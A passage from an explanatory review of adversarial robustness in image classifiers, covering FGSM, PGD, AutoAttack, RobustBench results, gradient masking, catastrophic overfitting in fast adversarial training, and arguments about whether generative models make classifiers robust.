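PGD, which Madry and colleagues made the standard multi-step attack, recomputes the gradient after every small step:

1. Start from the original image, or from a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Add α times the sign of the gradient, where the step size α is usually smaller than ε.
4. Project the result back into the budget by moving any value that has gone too far to the nearest allowed value, and clip it to the valid pixel range.
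5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and clipping,

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π(x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)))

Huang and colleagues use ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and ten steps to generate training images. If a pixel starts at 100 on the 0-to-255 scale and its slope stays positive, the first four steps move it to 102, 104, 106 and 108. The fifth step would take it to 110, but the projection returns it to 108. If every slope kept its sign, PGD would end at the same image as FGSM.

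PGD has an advantage over FGSM when the slopes change. In the earlier one-pixel example, where the correct class led by 0.1 − a + 4 · ReLU(a − 0.15), FGSM overshot the adversarial examples. PGD with steps of 0.04 moves to 0.04, 0.08 and then 0.12, where the lead is −0.02 and the classifier is wrong. The next step goes to 0.16, past the bend at 0.15. The slope there has the opposite sign, so the following step returns to 0.12.

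For an L2 budget, PGD repeats the L2 version of the step with length α, and the projection scales down the whole change if its length exceeds the budget. For instance, under a budget of 0.5, a change of length 0.6 is multiplied by 0.5/0.6.

Ten steps of PGD take about ten times as much computation as FGSM, and PGD can still get stuck in a local optimum. Testers therefore run it from several random starting points and increase the number of steps to see whether accuracy keeps falling. Habibi and colleagues used five restarts and tried 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps.

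The projection keeps PGD's changes to each pixel within the budget. The PGD formula printed by Hesse and colleagues omits it and adds a full step of 8/255 ten times. Taken literally, the formula would allow a pixel to change by up to 80/255, so a reader would have to check the code to know which attack they ran.

### AutoAttack

PGD leaves the tester to choose the step size, the number of steps and the loss, and a poor choice can make a weak classifier look robust. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein designed AutoAttack to remove these choices. In *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), they combined four attacks and fixed their settings for all datasets, models and norms:

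- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that raises the cross-entropy loss and adjusts its own step size, taking smaller steps when progress stalls.
- APGD-DLR works in the same way but uses a different loss, the difference of logits ratio.
- FAB looks for the smallest change that takes the image across a decision boundary.
- Square Attack is a black-box method that changes random square patches and keeps the changes that help, judging by the network's output scores.

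The second loss deals with a weakness of cross-entropy. Suppose the correct class has a logit of 3 and the next two classes have logits of 1 and 0. The cross-entropy loss is about 0.17. Multiplying all three logits by ten leaves the predicted class unchanged for every image, so it cannot make the network more robust, but the loss falls to about 0.000000002 and its gradient almost vanishes. The difference of logits ratio is

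−(correct logit − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third-largest logit)

It equals −2/3 before and after the multiplication, so its gradient still guides the attack.

Croce and Hein give two reasons for using such different attacks. On some classifiers one attack fails badly while another works well. Two attacks with similar scores may also succeed on different images, so counting an image as robust only if all four attacks fail on it lowers the bound. AutoAttack's score is still an upper bound, because other attacks could succeed where these four fail.

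### The RobustBench leaderboard

RobustBench uses AutoAttack to compare published classifiers. It accepts only models that generally have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same image, and do not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make gradients less useful to the attacker without removing adversarial examples. The rules exclude many randomised defences, including those that clean an image with a diffusion model.

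The best models listed on the leaderboard and in the software's guide on PyPI are as follows. The newest entries date from 2024.

| Images | Budget | Best model: clean accuracy | Best model: robust accuracy | Standard network: clean accuracy | Standard network: robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | L∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% | 94.78% | 0.0% |
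| ImageNet | L∞, 4/255 | 78.62% | 59.68% | 76.52% | 0.0% |

All three of the best models use adversarial training. The leading CIFAR-10 model under the L∞ budget was also trained on 300 million synthetic images. The network from Madry and colleagues' 2018 paper scores 44.04% on the same test, so the record has risen by almost 30 points. The best models are larger than the standard networks, so their clean accuracies are not a controlled comparison.

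The leaderboard does not cover every strong result. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports 71.0% L∞ robust accuracy under AutoAttack on ImageNet, for a billion-parameter network trained on a billion images. On CIFAR-10, Habibi and colleagues report 76.63% at 8/255, above the leaderboard's best. But their network is randomised and they tested it with a version of AutoAttack for random models, so they treat the leaderboard's figures only as context.

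Small differences in rank mean little. The top two ImageNet models score 59.68% and 59.56%, a gap of six images if the test uses 5,000, as in the guide's example. Testing both models on the same images gives a more precise comparison than using separate samples. But if exactly one model classified the image correctly under attack in, say, 400 cases, the 95% margin on the gap would be about ±0.8 points.

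RobustBench also accepts results from adaptive attacks, which researchers design for a particular model, and ranks each model by its lowest known score. MeanSparse would lead the CIFAR-10 table with 75.28% if only AutoAttack counted, but an adaptive attack reduced its score to 73.10%, which puts it second. Other models' scores fell by more, from 71.28% to 64.20% in one case and from 18.50% to 7.40% in another.

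### Certified accuracy

Certified accuracy is the share of images for which someone has proved that the network is correct and that no change within the budget can alter its answer. It is a lower bound on robust accuracy because an image without a proof counts as a failure, even if no adversarial example exists.

One CIFAR-10 network on the leaderboard has a certified accuracy of 32.24% at 8/255 and an accuracy of 32.64% under AutoAttack, so its true robust accuracy lies between the two. But its clean accuracy is only 44.73%. Huang and colleagues note that, compared with adversarially trained networks, certified defences often need much more computation to classify an image or resist actual attacks less well.

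### Can a test be too strong?

Hesse and colleagues kept FGSM and PGD to compare 326 ImageNet classifiers because AutoAttack is of little use for ranking networks that it fools almost completely. They ran both attacks at 8/255, divided the accuracy under each attack by clean accuracy, and took the geometric mean of the two ratios. A network that keeps 40% of its clean accuracy under FGSM and 10% under PGD scores √(0.40 × 0.10) = 0.20, which is also the average score they found.

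Under AutoAttack, nearly all the models without adversarial training had robustness scores below 0.1. The average score across all 326 models fell to 0.04, and the standard deviation fell from 0.11 to 0.03. Hesse and colleagues also combined robustness with eight other qualities, such as calibration and class balance, into an overall ranking. When AutoAttack was used to measure robustness, the few adversarially trained models scored so far above the rest on it that they took the top five places in that ranking.

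FGSM is practical for a study of this size because it takes little compute, has no setting except ε, and gives the same result each time on a deterministic network. It can also be accurate enough at small budgets, where it nearly matched PGD on MNIST. Low accuracy under FGSM proves that a classifier is vulnerable, because every successful attack is a real adversarial example.

But the collapse under AutoAttack is itself a finding: for most images, these networks have an adversarial example within the budget. The spread of scores under FGSM and PGD partly reflects how often those attacks miss it. The results from Hesse and colleagues show how misleading this can be:

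| Training | FGSM and PGD score | AutoAttack score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard supervised | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Supervised, 600 passes through the data | 0.47 | 0.05 |
| Adversarial | 0.52 | 0.68 |

Long training looks almost as effective as adversarial training under FGSM and PGD, but shows almost no benefit under AutoAttack. The adversarially trained row comes from a different set of network designs, but that can hardly explain a gap between 0.05 and 0.68.

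The two tests also probably used different budgets, since AutoAttack gives a higher score than the weaker attacks in the last row, which should not happen at the same ε. The AutoAttack scores for individual adversarially trained models closely match RobustBench's results at 4/255. If that was the budget, AutoAttack defeated the standard networks with changes half as large as those in the other test.

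Hesse and colleagues reply that almost none of their conclusions would differ under AutoAttack, and they cite criticism that its changes are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. Across all their models, the two scores have a rank correlation of 0.64, so the weaker attack only roughly matches AutoAttack's ranking. Running a strong attack at several smaller budgets would also give a graded score, separating the networks by how small a change fools them, but it would take more computation.

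## Why can a classifier withstand the one-step attack and still be easy to fool?

FGSM uses only the slope of the loss at the original image. If that slope is zero, misleading or random, the attack fails, even when a different change of the same size would fool the classifier. This is called gradient masking, and it can also defeat PGD, which follows gradients too. The usual causes are a saturated loss, an operation with no useful derivative, randomness inside the classifier, and a loss surface that bends sharply near the image.

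### Multiplying the logits by 100

The cat-and-dog network gave a photograph of a cat a logit of 3 for "cat" and 1 for "dog". With two classes, the gradient of its loss with respect to the pixels is

∇ₓJ = p(dog | x) · ∇ₓ(f(x)[dog] − f(x)[cat])

The probability of "dog" is 0.12, so the slopes are small, but FGSM uses only their signs.

Multiplying both logits by 100, like multiplying them by ten in the AutoAttack example, changes no prediction, so every adversarial example still works. But the margin between the logits grows from 2 to 200, and the probability of "dog" falls to about e^−200, or 10^−87. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10^−45, so the computer rounds this probability to zero. Every slope is then zero too. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the original photograph. PGD fails in the same way if it starts from that photograph.

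This happens to every correctly classified image whose original margin was above about 1.04. A network could therefore go from almost 0% accuracy under FGSM to nearly its clean accuracy without becoming any harder to fool. An attacker can avoid this by dividing the logits by 100, by computing in 64-bit arithmetic, or by using a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, as AutoAttack does.

Saturation can also arise without deliberate rescaling. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the margin grows, so long training tends to push the logits apart. A generative classifier compares log-probabilities that run into the thousands. If "cat" leads "dog" by 200, the class probabilities saturate in the same way.

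### Broken, random and vanishing gradients

Some defences block the gradient by design. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. All nine papers argued for robustness to white-box attacks, but none proved it. Seven defences relied on masked gradients. Attacks tailored to these seven defeated six completely and one partly.

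| Defence | What blocked the gradient | Accuracy its designers found | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | A conversion that jumps in steps | 50% | 0% |
| Rebuilding images from patches, and similar (ImageNet) | Operations with no derivative, plus randomness | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Randomness | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | A very long computation | 46% | 9% |

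Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. Athalye and his co-authors used the real encoding on the forward pass and a smooth approximation of it on the backward pass. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong but good enough to follow over many steps. The encoding's designers had combined it with adversarial training and measured 80% accuracy. The attack reduced that to 30%, lower than adversarial training achieves without the encoding.

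A randomised classifier gives a different gradient each time, so a step based on one draw may not work on the next. An attacker can get around this by averaging the gradient over many draws. One defence randomly switches off units inside the network, and its designers tested it with only a single gradient step. Averaging ten draws at each step of an iterative attack reduced its accuracy to 0% at ε = 0.031.

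Two of the seven defences used generative models. PixelDefend searches near the input for an image to which its generative model assigns a higher probability, then passes that image to an ordinary classifier. Its designers argued that adversarial examples mostly lie in low-probability regions. They dismissed an attack on the whole system because backpropagating through such a long search makes the gradients vanish. Athalye and colleagues attacked the whole system by again approximating the backward pass. They also found that adding PixelDefend to an adversarially trained network made it no more robust.

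Defense-GAN rebuilds the image with a generative adversarial network, a model trained to produce realistic images, before classifying it. It was the defence that partly withstood the attack, which succeeded on 45% of MNIST digits. But the generator could produce images that were close to real digits and still fooled the classifier. A perfect version of the defence would leave those images unchanged, so part of its resistance came from imperfect reconstruction.

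The two defences that did not rely on masking both used adversarial training.

### Training on FGSM images

A classifier's gradients can also become masked unintentionally. The best-documented case is training on FGSM images, where early results looked excellent. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network with equal weight on the loss for each clean digit and the loss for its FGSM version, and its error on FGSM digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%.

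The paper also reports that images designed to fool a network without adversarial training fooled the adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time. This looks suspicious in hindsight, because images made with the adversarially trained network's own gradients fooled it slightly less often.

*Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) applied the method to Inception v3, a large ImageNet classifier. The model correctly classified 76.6% of unaltered images and 88.7% of FGSM images at ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The attack was meant to lower accuracy but raised it by 12 points.

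They called the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its step, and the resulting pattern is simple enough that a network can learn to recognise it and infer the label from it. When they retrained the network with a one-step attack that aims for the least likely class, and so never uses the correct label, accuracy under that attack was 72–73%, below the clean accuracy of 77.3%.

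That looked like real robustness, but it disappeared under an iterative version of the same attack. At ε = 16, accuracy was 1.5%, compared with 0.7% for a network trained without attacked images.

Leaked labels may not fully explain why a classifier can be more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports this effect even when the attack did not use the true labels. It attributes the effect to the gradients before and after the attack, which had a slightly negative correlation at some small budgets, so a step meant to raise the loss can lower it.

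### How one-step training produces weak attacks

In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) identified the flaw in the training objective, which is that a network can achieve a low loss on FGSM images in two ways. It can answer correctly for every change within the budget, or its loss surface can bend so sharply near each image that FGSM produces a harmless change.

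A one-pixel example shows how such a bend works. Suppose the attacker can change the pixel by up to 0.1 in either direction, and the correct class's lead over the runner-up depends on the change as follows:

| Change to the pixel | −0.1 | −0.01 | 0 | +0.01 | +0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of the correct class | −0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.85 |

The lead changes linearly between neighbouring values. It falls at first as the pixel gets brighter from zero, so FGSM adds 0.1, but the classifier is more confident there than at zero. The adversarial example is at −0.1. An attacker could instead use half the budget for a random step before computing the gradient. Half the time, this step lands on −0.05, where the lead falls as the pixel gets darker, so a gradient step with the other half of the budget reaches −0.1.

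Tramèr and his co-authors tried this random first step on ImageNet networks, including Kurakin's adversarially trained Inception v3. Every attack targeted the least likely class with a total budget of 16/256. The table gives error rates.

| Attack | Standard Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| One step, using the network's own gradient | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step, using the gradient of Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
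| Random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |

Replacing the first of two gradient steps with a random step made the attack on the adversarially trained network stronger, so the gradient at the original image was less useful than a random direction. Saturation doesn't explain this, because the network's average gradient was larger than the standard network's (0.17 against 0.10). One-step images made from the adversarially trained network were also less effective against other networks, which suggests that training had made the attack produce weaker images, as well as changing how the network responded to them.

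Tramèr and colleagues proposed computing some of the training attacks from other, fixed networks, because training the classifier does not change those networks' gradients. This reduced Inception v3's error on the most effective transferred attack from 40.8% to 33.4%. White-box attacks with several steps, or with the random first step, still succeeded about as often as before.

### Catastrophic overfitting

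Multi-step adversarial training avoids much of this trouble but needs far more computation, so researchers kept looking for a one-step version that worked. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) found that a small change, starting the FGSM step from a random point within the budget, could be enough. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 50-step PGD | Training time |
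|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the original image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 minutes |
| FGSM from a random point | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| The same, with a step of 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| The same, with a step of 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

A classifier that withstands the one-step attack can also be robust to stronger attacks. For small MNIST networks, Wong and colleagues calculated the exact worst case at ε = 0.1 and verified 96.8% accuracy after FGSM training and 96.7% after PGD training.

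The zeros in the table are cases of what they named catastrophic overfitting, in which PGD accuracy rises for a while during training and then suddenly collapses. Stopping early preserves some of that accuracy, but only if someone runs PGD during training to detect the collapse.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, tracked one such run. Around the 23rd epoch (pass through the training images), accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. Anyone who measured only FGSM accuracy would have concluded that the classifier had become much more robust.

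They connected the collapse to a loss of local linearity, which they measured by comparing the gradient at an image with the gradient at a random point η within the budget:

gradient alignment = average of cos(∇ₓJ(x), ∇ₓJ(x + η))

A value of 1 means the gradient points in the same direction throughout the region, so one step reaches the worst case. The value dropped sharply at the collapse.

The two groups disagree about why a random start helps. Wong's group thought it exposed the network to more varied changes. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by removing that variety from PGD training, so that every pixel changed by exactly ε up or down. The network was just as robust, with 50.64% accuracy compared with 50.48% without the restriction. They argue that a random start makes the average change shorter, which makes the linear approximation more accurate. Wong's recommended settings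 give changes about as long as a plain FGSM step of 7/255. With early stopping, training with that plain step reached 45.35% accuracy, almost the same as the 45.60% with a random start.

This is good evidence that randomness is not essential. It also explains why a random start is a fragile remedy, since shorter changes only postpone the problem. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's tests, a random start prevented the collapse up to a budget of 9/255, but accuracy was 0% at 10/255. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) reports that a random start delayed the collapse from epoch 20 to epoch 70. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's remedy, GradAlign, adds a term to the training loss that rewards gradient alignment.

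### Remedies in 2025 and 2026

*SORA* (2026) groups the many later remedies by strategy, such as adding noise to the attack or adapting its step size. Other remedies reuse changes from earlier in training, and a 2025 method called LIET removes label information from the process. *FastAT Benchmark* (2026) compares such methods under one protocol.

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) used the benchmark's results to evaluate a new remedy. The table gives selected accuracies under AutoAttack at 8/255.

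| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% |
| FGSM from a random point | 43.09% | 21.42% |
| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% |
| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% |
| Pan's method | 50.45% | 27.15% |
| Multi-step PGD | 44.33% | 21.44% |
| Multi-step PGD with averaged weights | 50.49% | 26.90% |

Plain FGSM scores well above zero here because the protocol saves the version of the network that did best under PGD on held-out images. Even so, the best one-step methods now match multi-step training on these small networks, and Pan's takes about half as long. Weight averaging adds six points to the multi-step score on CIFAR-10, so the last row is the fairer comparison.

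Pan based the remedy on an analysis of the collapse, which took only 75 batches of training images. A running average of the network's weights stayed robust throughout. Pan moved the weights in a straight line from this average to their values after the collapse. Along this line, the training loss varied by no more than 7.5%, while PGD accuracy lost about three-quarters of its value. The loss therefore provides almost no signal for undoing the damage. Pan's method monitors PGD accuracy on held-out images and resets the weights to their average when that accuracy drops by more than eight points.

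*Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) offers a different account, comparing the attack pattern to a backdoor trigger, a mark planted in training images that makes a network give a chosen answer. This is close to Kurakin's idea of a leaked label. The accounts are compatible because a network could learn the trigger and lose its local linearity as a result, with nothing in training to restore it.

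Nobody has shown that the problem is solved. Half of Pan's CIFAR-10 runs collapsed without the reset and none of the four runs with it did, but four successes are too few to rule out a failure rate as high as 53%. In one failed run, PGD accuracy stayed high on the held-out images while robustness on the test images disappeared, so the monitor would not have detected the failure.

Pan also found that a short iterative attack can be as misleading as FGSM. After the collapse, accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86%, but ten-step PGD defeated the network.

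### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients. A reader can look for most of them in a paper's tables.

- **A one-step attack beats an iterative one.** An iterative attack with the same budget can reach every image that FGSM can, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
- **A black-box attack beats a white-box one.** Extra knowledge should never hurt the attacker. Thermometer encoding with adversarial training showed this sign: accuracy was 80% under the designers' white-box attack but 67% on images transferred from another network.
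- **Accuracy stays above zero at a very large ε.** With no limit on the change, the attacker can replace a cat with a dog. Even ε = 0.5 on the 0-to-1 scale is enough to turn every image the same uniform grey. The classifier must then give them all one answer, which is right for only 10% of CIFAR-10.
- **Random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.** They suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
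- **A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.** Kurakin's label-leaking network was more accurate at ε = 8 than at ε = 2.

The list does not cover every case. After catastrophic overfitting, PGD beats FGSM, as it should, but the enormous gap between them is a sign of the problem. A small gap is normal in a robust network. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) found that adversarial training flattens the loss surface, so simple attacks work nearly as well as complex ones. But a small gap can also mean that both attacks have failed for the same reason.

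### A flat accuracy curve

In the thesis *Epistemic Deep Learning*, Manchingal (2025) tested a random-set neural network, which assigns degrees of belief to sets of classes, such as "cat or dog", as well as to single classes. On CIFAR-10, it appeared far more robust than a standard convolutional network.

| Network and attack | ε = 0 | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-set, FGSM | 93.53% | 63.42% | 61.73% | 61.67% | 60.35% |
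| Random-set, PGD | 93.53% | 60.23% | 59.98% | 59.97% | 59.97% |
| Standard, FGSM | 92.08% | 41.54% | 20.88% | 9.18% | 4.05% |
| Standard, PGD | 92.08% | 23.82% | 2.47% | 0.04% | 0% |

PGD does slightly better than FGSM against the random-set network, so the first warning sign is absent. The last one is clearly present, because accuracy drops by about 30 points at the smallest budget and then barely changes as the budget grows tenfold. Under PGD it is exactly 59.97% at every budget from 0.02 to 0.05. Ten steps of 1/255 can move a pixel by at most 0.039, which explains why raising the budget beyond that has no effect, but not why accuracy is the same at 0.02 and 0.03.

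Manchingal argues that the attacks do not affect the network because it makes correct predictions with zero loss and zero gradient. An earlier paper on the same design, *Random-Set Neural Networks (RS-NN)* (2023), says that it "circumvents" FGSM. But this is the same situation as when the logits are multiplied by 100. If the gradient is exactly zero, FGSM leaves the image unchanged, and so does PGD when it starts from the original image, as Manchingal's version does. The plateau at 60% would then be the share of test images that the attacks never altered, and a larger budget would make no difference.

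The comparison with other networks is also suspicious. At a budget of about 8/255, the random-set network would be well ahead of Madry and colleagues' adversarially trained network on the RobustBench leaderboard, despite having had no adversarial training.

Manchingal reports only these two gradient-based attacks, so the figures don't show whether the network is robust on the remaining 60% of images. Several tests that take little compute could settle this: starting PGD from random points, attacking the outputs before they saturate, trying adversarial images made for the standard network, or running Square Attack, which uses no gradients. Raising ε to 0.5 would also check the attack itself, because any accuracy above 10% at that size would prove that the attack had missed adversarial examples.

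## Why might learning what images look like protect a classifier?

Researchers have given two reasons to expect that learning to model images would make a classifier robust, rather than only making it look robust because its gradients are misleading. The first is that attacked images may differ from natural ones in ways that a model of natural images can detect. The second is that a generative model has to account for the whole image, so changing a few fragile cues might not be enough to change its classification.

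### Attacks leave the surface of natural images

If a computer picked each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at random, the result would look like static. Photographs of cats differ in far fewer than 3,072 ways, such as pose, lighting and the colour of the fur. Researchers therefore picture the photographs in a class as lying on or near a manifold, a surface with few dimensions inside the much larger space of possible images. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) estimates from the distances between neighbouring images that each CIFAR-10 class has about 20 dimensions.

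The off-manifold argument has four steps:

1. Natural images lie near a surface with few dimensions.
2. The training images all come from that surface, so training constrains the classifier's answers there and hardly anywhere else.
3. An attack pushes the image a short way off the surface, where the classifier's answers are unreliable.
4. A model that has learned the shape of the surface can detect the push, or give the right label in spite of it.

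Networks can give confident answers to images far from any photograph. When Goodfellow and colleagues fed 1,000 images of pure noise to a CIFAR-10 network, it gave some class a probability above 50% for 93.4% of them. Salvatore and colleagues started from noise and adjusted the pixels until a standard network was more than 90% confident of a chosen class. The resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions. They argue that a high-confidence region with so many dimensions passes close to almost any image of another class. Across 18 networks, those whose regions had fewer dimensions tended to have higher robust accuracy. The random starting points probably account for part of the 3,060 figure, and the correlation doesn't show that shrinking the regions would make a network robust.

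In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) tested the third step on a dataset whose surface they knew exactly. They generated letters from 1,000 fonts, with random shifts, rotations and changes in size. After attacking a classifier, they searched for the point on the surface closest to each adversarial image, keeping the letter and font fixed. The closest point was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved the image at nearly a right angle to the surface. They found the same pattern on handwritten characters, using a rough approximation of the surface.

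*Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparibility* (Haldar, Xing and colleagues, 2024) suggests why a classifier might be weak in those directions. Suppose a classifier has to separate birds from insects. Wing length varies a lot and separates most of them, but some insects have longer wings than a hummingbird, so the classifier also needs to check for a beak. A classifier trained by gradient descent learns quickly from features that vary a lot and slowly from those that vary little. It can therefore reach perfect accuracy with a boundary that depends too little on the beak and passes close to many animals.

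On this account, longer training or a better optimiser could fix the problem without any model of images, and Haldar and his co-authors report large gains from both. Those gains need a strong test, because the networks that Hesse and colleagues trained for 600 passes through the data also looked robust under FGSM and PGD, but not under AutoAttack.

### Harmless noise leaves the surface too

The main evidence that a generative model can detect attacks comes from *PixelDefend* (2017). Song, Nowozin and colleagues trained a PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it, on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. They then attacked a separate classifier with FGSM and several other methods, at ε = 8 on the 0-to-255 scale. The PixelCNN typically gave the attacked images a likelihood several orders of magnitude lower than the clean ones, although its training used no information about the attacks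 or the classifier.

But random noise also lowered the likelihood, and it reduced the classifier's accuracy far less. This is unsurprising because almost any change to the pixels is nearly perpendicular to the surface. If the surface has 20 dimensions, on average only 20/3,072 of a random change's squared length, or about 0.65%, lies along it. Leaving the surface therefore can't distinguish an effective attack from harmless noise, and a detector that relies on low likelihood will also reject some noisy photographs that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

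PixelDefend itself, which uses the PixelCNN to clean images before classifying them, gave little protection once Athalye and colleagues attacked the whole system.

### An improbable image can still get the wrong label

A model can correctly treat an attacked image as improbable and still mislabel it. A hybrid model that learns p(y | x) and p(x) scores each label by

log p(y | x) + log p(x)

The image term has the same value for every label, so it cancels when the model compares them. Take the photograph to which the cat-and-dog network gave an 88% probability of "cat", and suppose an attack reverses the two probabilities while making the image much less probable:

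| | Label term, cat | Label term, dog | Image term | Total, cat | Total, dog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | −0.13 | −2.13 | −5,000 | −5,000.13 | −5,002.13 |
| After the attack | −2.13 | −0.13 | −5,300 | −5,302.13 | −5,300.13 |

The image term falls by 300 for both labels, so "dog" leads by the same margin as it would with the label term alone.

The image term can therefore improve the choice of label only during training, by changing weights that it shares with the label term. If separate networks computed the two terms, training one to model images would leave the other as vulnerable as before. With shared weights, learning to model images might lead the network to use more robust features, but the formula does not guarantee this.

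The model can also use p(x) to decide when to refuse an answer. In *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019) rejected an image when its log p(x) was too many standard deviations below the training average. One of their models ignored p(x) when choosing a label but could still use it to detect attacks, and it detected attacks better than it resisted them. A fair test of such a system must let the attacker target the detector too.

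In a generative classifier, the likelihood p(x | y) differs between labels, so it affects the decision. Li and her co-authors relate this likelihood to the image's distance from each class's surface. A generative classifier could therefore still label a cat image correctly after an attack if the image remained closer to the cat surface than to the dog surface. But the attacker only has to close the gap between the two likelihoods, even if both fall by far more than that gap.

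Some classifiers called "generative" do not compare likelihoods. *API-Net*, by Dong, Liu and colleagues, starts from a formula for the joint probability of image and label, then removes the terms that are the same for every label. The remaining term is the output of an adversarially trained discriminative network, after a search near the input for the image that best fits each class. The image's own probability does not affect which label is chosen.

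### Accounting for the whole image

The other argument applies whether or not attacks leave the surface. A discriminative classifier can ignore anything that does not help it predict the label. Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) point out in *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* that a generative model of each class cannot discard any of the input. Dong's group adds that such a model can check whether the features of a class are present. To turn a cat into a dog, an attacker might then have to change its ears, muzzle and fur, not just a faint texture.

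But a model can account for every feature and still give a fragile one too much weight. In the earlier example, feature A was +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and feature B was +0.05 for cats and −0.05 for dogs. Suppose both features now vary normally around these values, with standard deviations of 0.2 for A and 0.01 for B, and a generative classifier has learned these distributions perfectly. The attacker again changes each feature of an average cat by 0.1, so A becomes 0.9 and B becomes −0.05.

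Each feature lowers the image's log-likelihood under a class by half the square of its distance from the class average, measured in standard deviations:

| | Penalty from A | Penalty from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| As a cat | 0.1 | 50 | 50.1 |
| As a dog | 45.1 | 0 | 45.1 |

The image's log-likelihood is 5 units higher for "dog" than for "cat", so the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 99.3%. Its model of what cats and dogs look like is correct, but feature B varies so little in clean images that a small change to it outweighs the obvious evidence from feature A. A discriminative classifier that had learned the exact class probabilities would give the same answer.

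The generative model does make the image easy to flag as unusual, because its total penalty is 45 even under the better of the two classes, compared with about 1 for an ordinary image. In this example, modelling the whole image helps only if the classifier is allowed to refuse to answer.

The argument is more plausible for real networks, because they don't learn exact probabilities. Discriminative training can stop improving a network once a convenient cue fits the training images. If that cue is fragile, a generative objective might help by forcing the network to learn sturdier features it would otherwise neglect. How much this helps depends on how much weight those features get in the final decision.

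### A label is worth 3.3 bits

Fetaya and his co-authors give a reason why the generative objective may give the label very little weight. Maximum-likelihood training minimises the number of bits needed to describe an image and its label, which is the bits for the image plus the bits for the label given the image. With ten equally common classes, a model that guesses the label at random needs log₂ 10, or 3.3 bits, for the label. At 3 bits per dimension, a CIFAR-10 image takes 3 × 3,072 = 9,216 bits. Perfect classification would therefore reduce the total by less than 0.04%, so a model can have a nearly perfect likelihood and still classify badly.

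They demonstrated this with a flow, an invertible network that computes exact likelihoods, trained with and without an extra classification loss on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Accuracy | Bits per dimension (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood only | 56.8% | 3.47 |
| Likelihood and classification loss | 83.2% | 3.54 |

The better classifier uses 0.07 more bits per dimension, or about 215 more bits per image. Predicting the label correctly instead of guessing at random reduces the total by far less than that, so maximum likelihood favours the worse classifier.

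The same imbalance makes wrong labels hard to detect. A ten-class model assigns 99.999% probability to "cat" when the image's log-likelihood is only about 20 bits higher under "cat" than under every other class. Log-likelihoods vary much more than that between photographs, so a cat photograph labelled "dog" does not have an unusually low likelihood.

This argument concerns what training rewards, and it doesn't prove that a generative classifier can't be accurate. Giving the label more weight restores much of the accuracy, but also makes the objective more like a discriminative classifier's.

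### High likelihood does not mean a natural image

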